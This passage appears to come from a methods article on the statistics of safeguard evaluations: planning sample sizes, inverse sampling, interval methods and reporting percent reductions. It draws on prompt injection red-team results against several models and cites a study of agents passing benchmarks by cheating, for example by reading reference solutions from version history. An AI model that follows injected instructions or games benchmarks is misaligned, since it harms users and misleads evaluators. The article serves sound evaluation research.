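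The participants in a vaccine trial also roughly resemble the people who will receive the vaccine, so the placebo group's 0.93% is some evidence of how common the disease was where the trial took place. In an AI safety evaluation, the evaluator chooses the prompts, often because they are difficult, so the baseline failure rate depends on those choices as well as on the model. Reporting the absolute effect, as CONSORT advises, is still useful for AI because it shows how rare failures were in the test, but an absolute reduction of 0.29 percentage points in 14 selected scenarios does not predict how many failures users will avoid.

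Attackers can respond to a safeguard much faster than a virus can evolve to evade a vaccine. Participants in a blinded trial don't know which injection they received, so the vaccine has little effect on how much they expose themselves to infection. An attacker can see that an attempt failed and try something else, as Shade did in the computer-use test. The Gray Swan benchmark instead reuses a fixed set of attacks, so a reduction measured on it applies to attackers who don't change their methods when the safeguard stops them.

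## Planning the sample and choosing what to report

An AI evaluator can first decide how many failures would make the interval narrow enough, then work out how many tests to run. Vaccine researchers plan trials the same way, deciding how many cases they need before they work out how many volunteers to recruit.

### How many failures a comparison needs

Suppose both conditions will have the same number of trials. If the baseline expects λ failures and the true risk ratio is R, the treated condition expects Rλ. The variance of the log ratio is then about

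1/λ + 1/(Rλ) = (1 + 1/R) / λ

Now suppose that a safeguard's true reduction is 80%, and the evaluator wants the lower end of the 95% interval to sit at 50%. In terms of the risk ratio, the estimate should be 0.2 and the upper limit, U, should be 0.5. The log method places that limit 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, so

1.96 × √[(1 + 1/R) / λ] = ln(U/R)

Solving for the expected number of baseline failures gives

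λ = 1.96² × (1 + 1/R) / [ln(U/R)]²

With R = 0.2 and U = 0.5, the required number of baseline failures is 3.84 × 6 / 0.84, or about 28. At a baseline failure rate of 0.1%, the evaluator needs 28,000 trials per condition.

That plan works only about half the time. It puts the lower limit at 50% if the estimate is exactly 80%, but the estimate is about as likely to fall below 80% as above it. The Poisson probabilities of all the pairs of counts that put the lower limit at 50% or higher add up to 52%.

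To raise the chance to 80%, which statisticians call 80% power, the evaluator replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84. The extra 0.84 standard errors leave room for an unlucky estimate, because a normally distributed estimate is worse than that only 20% of the time. The number of failures roughly doubles:

| True reduction | Lower limit wanted | Baseline failures for even odds | Baseline failures for 80% power | Trials per condition at a 0.1% baseline, 80% power |
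|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 24 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 80% | 0% | 9 | 19 | 19,000 |
| 80% | 50% | 28 | 57 | 57,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 17 | 34 | 34,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 88 | 180 | 180,000 |

The formula is only approximate when fewer than about five failures are expected in the treated condition, as in the second and fourth rows. Opus 5's fall from 15 successful attacks to 7 is a 53% reduction. If that is the true reduction, an evaluator would need about 43 successful attacks at baseline for an 80% chance of excluding zero. That takes about 8,000 attempts per condition, compared with the 2,800 in the test.

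These numbers assume independent trials. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in the same scenario, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the required number of trials from 57,000 to about 108,000. Using the same scenarios in both conditions can offset part of that increase.

The treated condition should get more trials than the baseline because it has fewer failures and so contributes more of the variance. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when the treated condition has 1/√R times as many trials as the baseline, where R is the treated failure rate divided by the baseline failure rate. For an 80% reduction, that is 2.2 times as many. This split needs about 13% fewer trials in total than an equal split for the same precision.

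### Running each condition until it has failed enough

The formula depends on the baseline failure rate, which the evaluator may know only roughly. Suppose a pilot run of 2,800 trials produces three failures. The exact 95% interval for the rate is 0.02% to 0.31%, so a plan for 57 baseline failures could require anywhere from 18,000 to 258,000 trials per condition. If the evaluator assumes a rate of 0.1% but the true rate is 0.05%, 57,000 trials will produce about 28 failures and the power will fall back to about 50%.

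Inverse sampling avoids this problem by fixing the number of failures and letting the number of trials vary. The evaluator runs each condition until it has failed k times and records the trials it took, N₀ for the baseline and N₁ for the treated condition. The estimated risk ratio is

(k/N₁) / (k/N₀) = N₀/N₁

If the baseline takes 10,000 trials to fail ten times and the treated condition takes 50,000, the estimated ratio is 0.2 and the reduction is 80%.

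The interval comes from the waiting times. When failures are rare and independent, the number of trials from one failure to the next follows nearly an exponential distribution with mean 1/p. Adding k of these gaps and multiplying by 2p gives a quantity with a chi-squared distribution on 2k degrees of freedom. The ratio of two independent quantities of this kind follows an F distribution, so

R × N₁/N₀ follows F(2k, 2k)

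where R is the true risk ratio. Neither failure rate appears in that distribution. If F* is its 97.5th percentile, the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by F* to the estimate multiplied by F*. An evaluator therefore knows how wide the interval will be, in relative terms, before running a single trial.

| Failures in each condition | F* | Interval around an estimated reduction of 80% | Expected total trials, 0.1% baseline and a true reduction of 80% |
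|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.72 | 26% to 95% | 30,000 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 51% to 92% | 60,000 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 62% to 89% | 120,000 |
| 50 | 1.48 | 70% to 87% | 300,000 |

Stopping each condition after a set number of failures takes about as many trials as a design that fixes the number of trials in advance. With ten failures in each condition, the lower confidence limit for the percent reduction has about an even chance of reaching 50%, the same as in a fixed design with 56,000 trials split equally. With 20 failures in each, the chance is a little over 80%. The advantage of stopping by failures is that a wrong guess about the baseline rate changes the number of trials needed without affecting the precision.

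The estimate is still slightly biased. Its average is k/(k − 1) times the true ratio, so with ten failures, the estimate of a true 80% reduction averages 78%. With a fixed number of trials, the ratio has no average.

Every interval in the table is finite and keeps its coverage however low the baseline rate is. The proof that no method can guarantee both doesn't apply here, because it relies on evaluations that end with no failures in either condition, and an inverse sample never ends that way. However, the size of an inverse sample has no upper limit. At a baseline rate of 1 in 28 million, ten failures would take about 280 million trials. Any practical limit on the number of trials makes the proof apply again, because an evaluator who stops after 100,000 baseline trials would almost always see no failures at that rate.

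A treated condition that never fails would keep the evaluator running forever, so the plan needs a cap on treated trials. If the baseline reaches k failures in N₀ trials and the treated condition reaches its cap of n₁ trials without failing, the upper limit has the same form as the exact limit for zero treated failures:

R ≤ (N₀/n₁) × (40^(1/k) − 1)

With ten baseline failures in 10,000 trials and a cap of 50,000, the risk ratio is at most 0.089, a reduction of at least 91%.

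The stopping rule must depend only on each condition's own failure count and on a cap set in advance. These intervals are not valid if the evaluator stops when the reduction looks impressive. The failures must also be independent. An adaptive attacker who breaks one scenario can succeed there ten times in a few minutes, but those successes are not independent. The evaluator could draw new scenarios until the attacker has broken ten different ones. At the rate in the Opus 5 computer-use test, where the attacker broke 1 scenario in 14, that would take about 140 scenarios.

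### Whether a percent reduction carries over

An evaluator who cannot run tens of thousands of trials can use stronger attacks to raise the baseline. At a baseline of 7.14%, the rate for Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test, an evaluator can expect 57 failures in about 800 attempts. But the result measures the reduction under stronger attacks, and it is informative about rare failures only if the percent reduction stays about the same as the baseline falls.

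The main argument for relative measures is that they can carry over from one model to another. If a filter blocks 70% of attacks regardless of which model is behind it, a developer can measure the 70% on a weak model and apply it to a strong one. An absolute reduction cannot carry over like this, because a safeguard that removes five percentage points from a 7% failure rate cannot remove five points from a rate of 0.5%.

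Anthropic's coding test allows a check because it measured the same kind of probes on models whose baseline rates differ by a factor of 60. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per configuration. The counts below are the whole numbers that match the published rates. The intervals assume independent attempts and use the log method for Opus 4.8 and the score method with skewness correction for the other models.

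| Model and mode | Successes without and with probes | Absolute reduction, percentage points | Percent reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 1,395 to 329 | 13.33 | 76% | 74% to 79% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 562 to 167 | 4.94 | 70% | 65% to 75% |
| Opus 5, thinking | 45 to 14 | 0.39 | 69% | 44% to 83% |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 33 to 14 | 0.24 | 58% | 22% to 78% |
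| Sonnet 5, thinking | 25 to 7 | 0.23 | 72% | 38% to 89% |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 23 to 10 | 0.16 | 57% | 10% to 80% |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 36 to 33 | 0.04 | 8% | −47% to 43% |

Excluding Mythos 5, the percent reductions lie between 57% and 76%, while the absolute reductions differ by a factor of about 80. A common reduction of 74% fits these six configurations reasonably well. If all six truly had this reduction, chance would produce this much spread about 9% of the time.

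Mythos 5 doesn't fit a 74% reduction, which would have left the attacker with about 9 successes instead of 33. On the log scale, the gap between Mythos 5 and the other configurations is about five standard errors. Clustering within scenarios adds uncertainty, but the gap would still be 2.6 standard errors if clustering quadrupled the variance. The baseline rate cannot explain the difference, because Mythos 5's baseline rate of 0.45% lies between the two rates for Opus 5. A developer who had measured the probes only on Opus 4.8 would have badly overestimated how much they reduce successful attacks on Mythos 5.

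The percent reduction also varies by type of task. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the probes cut successful attacks by 29% to 43% in the five configurations with more than 20 baseline successes, including Mythos 5 at 43%. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, the reduction was 70% in coding and 29% in computer use. The attackers also differed, since Shade had trained on earlier models for the coding test but optimized directly against the test cases in the computer-use test.

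The percent reduction is therefore a reasonable first guess for a similar model on the same kind of task, until someone measures it on that model. It carries over much better than the absolute reduction.

### What absolute reductions add

Absolute reductions show how many successful attacks a safeguard prevents for a given number of attempts. In the coding test, the probes prevented one successful attack for every 7.5 attempts on Opus 4.8 without thinking and one for every 615 attempts on Sonnet 5 without thinking. The percent reductions, 76% and 57%, don't show how large that difference is. A safeguard that slows the product or blocks legitimate work could be worth using on Opus 4.8 but not on Sonnet 5.

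An absolute reduction also keeps a finite interval when the baseline has no failures.

The weakness of an absolute reduction is that it depends on how hard the test is. To predict the benefit in use, a developer needs both kinds of information:

failures avoided = number of attacks × failure rate in use without the safeguard × percent reduction

Suppose users face a million attacks, and 0.01% of them, or 100, would succeed without probes. A 70% reduction would prevent 70 of those successes, and an 8% reduction would prevent 8. The percent reduction comes from the test and may not hold in use, and the failure rate in use has to come from monitoring.

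### Alternatives to a percent reduction

An upper limit on the treated failure rate can be calculated without a baseline, and it stays finite when there are no failures. With the probes, Opus 5 had 7 successful attacks in 2,800 computer-use attempts, so the exact one-sided 95% limit is 0.47%. A developer can compare that limit with a threshold set in advance, such as 1%. The limit is the better measure for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, but it does not show whether the safeguard helped, because a model that resists attacks well on its own would have an equally low limit even with a useless filter.

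Another option is the probability of at least one failure over many attempts. If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of success per attempt, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts. They also tested Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one response per request, none counted as a success. With 100 responses per request, their language-model judge marked at least one as a success for half of the requests. Part of that rise may come from the judge's false alarms, which accumulate as responses are added.

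This probability shows what a percent reduction means against a persistent attacker. At the observed computer-use rates, the probes reduce the chance that at least one of 100 attacks on Opus 5 succeeds from 42% to 22%. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance falls only from 99.5% to 92%. An evaluator can get an interval for this chance by putting each end of the failure rate's interval through the formula. For Opus 5 with probes, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.10% to 0.52%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks is between 10% and 40%. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same fixed failure rate, which is doubtful given the clustering in Anthropic's results.

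Irregular, a security company that tests AI models on hacking challenges, proposes expected cost per success in *When Success Rates Mislead*, defined as the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. In one challenge, on misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In another, on moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The second challenge had the higher success rate, but each success cost over four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many attackers can afford to keep trying.

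Irregular designed the measure for attacks that a model carries out, but it works equally well for attacks on a model. If the cost per attempt stays the same, halving the success rate doubles the cost per success, and reducing the rate by 80% multiplies the cost by five. Uncertainty in the risk ratio therefore carries over to the cost per success. For Opus 5 in the computer-use test, the probes multiplied the attacker's expected cost by 2.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.5.

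With no successes, the estimated cost per success is infinite, so Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is different from one abandoned after $2. By the rule of three, spending $10,000 without a success implies, with 95% confidence, that the expected cost per success is at least about $3,300.

Cost matters most for attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing when they fail. Irregular points out that cost is a poor guide when a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes off the route. Prices also fall, so a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Publishing token counts as well as dollar costs lets readers update the estimate.

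None of these measures distinguishes a harmless failure from a disastrous one. A safeguard that stopped eight minor attacks out of 15 but missed the seven serious ones would still show a 53% reduction. In its comment on NIST's draft practices, Princeton University argues that rare catastrophic failures can be worse than frequent harmless ones, and asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as averages.

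### What evaluators publish now

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) repeats a familiar complaint that benchmark evaluations in general neglect sampling error. Practice varies even within one document. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives margins of error for its multi-turn tests on election integrity, such as 91% plus or minus 4%. Its prompt injection tables give none, and according to their captions, the best scores are highlighted without taking the margin of error into account.

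When researchers give intervals for rare failures, they usually report them for single rates. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that pass a benchmark task by exploiting a flaw in it, for example by finding the reference solution in the project's version history. It counts a task as a violation if the agent cheated in any passing attempt, and plots a 95% Wilson interval around each model's violation rate. On one coding benchmark, the rate was 71 of 104 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The Wilson interval for 0 of 96 extends to 3.8%.

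They reasonably call the comparisons between models descriptive and give no interval for the change, because the test configurations differed. For the fall from 71 to zero, the MOVER interval for the reduction starts at 94%, so sampling error matters much less than the unequal conditions. On another benchmark, the rate tripled from 1.49% for Opus 4.8 to 4.48% for Opus 5, but this was a change from one task to three out of 67. If we treat the tasks as separate samples, an exact interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to about 158.

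Luo and colleagues also check whether the choice of tasks distorts the result. A model that stops cheating on a task often fails it, and the task then drops out of the denominator. Across all the tasks that each model passed, the violation rate fell from 73% for Claude Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1, a reduction of 85%. Among the 36 tasks that both models passed, the number with violations fell from 24 to 4, a reduction of 83%. Readers need both comparisons to see that the selection hardly matters here.

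A stricter policy is to withhold estimates that rest on too few events. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three prompt injection detectors and measured how confident each one was about the attacks it missed. When a detector missed fewer than ten attacks in a test, Biswas withheld the confidence estimate and its interval but still reported the share of attacks missed, with a bootstrap interval.

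Applied to percent reductions, a minimum of ten baseline failures would stop most of the worst headlines. Withholding the interval too would be a mistake, because small counts can be informative. Nine baseline failures and no treated failures, in equal numbers of trials, show a reduction of at least 49%. Selective publication would also bias the results that do appear. An evaluator can instead publish every result and let the counts determine what comes first:

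| Result | What to lead with |
|---|---|
| No failures in either condition | An upper limit for each failure rate, with no percent reduction |
| Failures only in the baseline | The smallest reduction compatible with the data, such as "at least 64%" |
| Failures only in the treated condition | The smallest increase compatible with the data |
| Failures in both, fewer than ten in the baseline | Both counts and the interval |
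| Failures in both, ten or more in the baseline | The percent reduction with its interval, beside the absolute reduction |

The threshold of ten failures is a convention, and nothing changes abruptly between nine and ten. Even with ten failures in each condition, the confidence interval extends by a factor of about 2.4 on either side of the estimated ratio.

### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish guidance on AI evaluation, but it deals mainly with tests of what models can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. One of the draft's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's description, this part separates variation between a model's repeated answers from variation due to the choice of test questions. It also suggests publishing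 results for individual items as well as totals, and qualifying the claims evaluators draw from them. Item-level results would solve several problems in Anthropic's tables, because readers could see which scenarios produced failures in each condition.

NIST's statistical report, by Keller and colleagues, adds that evaluators should state which quantity they are estimating, because two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a more general four-stage method for designing assessments. NIST accepted comments on it until October 6.

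The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators balance statistical power against budget when choosing the numbers of items and trials, grade every model's outputs with the same criteria and graders, and check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. This advice all applies to percent reductions, but most percent reductions in AI safety fall into one of the categories the document places outside its scope: safeguard testing, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results.

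The UK's AI Security Institute also offers HiBayES, software for modeling grouped results, but it isn't a reporting standard. Among researchers, Nguyen and colleagues come closest to providing one for attack tests. They ask evaluators to define success explicitly, use the same number of responses for each attack, validate their judges, and report the cumulative failure rate over repeated attempts.

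### A model report

The table uses Anthropic's coding results for Opus 5 with thinking to show how a developer could report one comparison. The intervals are calculated from the published rates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Opus 5 with thinking, without probes (baseline) and with probes (treated) |
| Failure | The model follows an instruction hidden in material it reads during a coding task |
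| Attacker | Shade, trained on the same scenarios against earlier models |
| Trials | 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each, 8,000 attempts per condition |
| Successful attacks | 45 without probes, 14 with probes |
| Attack success rates | 0.56% (95% interval 0.42% to 0.75%) and 0.18% (0.10% to 0.29%), Wilson method |
| Absolute reduction | 0.39 percentage points (0.20 to 0.58), normal approximation |
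| Percent reduction in successful attempts | 69% (44% to 83%), score method with skewness correction, for these 40 scenarios, treating attempts as independent |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 without probes, 4 with probes |
| Percent reduction in those scenarios | 69% (18% to 89%), MOVER from Wilson intervals, treating the conditions as separate samples |
| Judge error | No published rate; false alarms on 0.1% of attempts would account for about 8 successes in each condition, and removing them would raise the reduction in successful attempts to 84% |

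If there is room for only one sentence, it could read: "In 40 coding scenarios, probes cut successful attacks from 45 to 14 in 8,000 attempts each, and the number of scenarios broken from 13 to 4, a reduction of 69% (95% interval 18% to 89%)." The wider interval belongs in that sentence because most readers will assume the result applies to coding tasks in general.

Anthropic could tighten the interval without running another attempt. If the four scenarios that the attacker broke with the probes were among the 13 it broke without them, the paired formula gives 30% to 86%. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario, for both conditions, would let anyone check whether they were.
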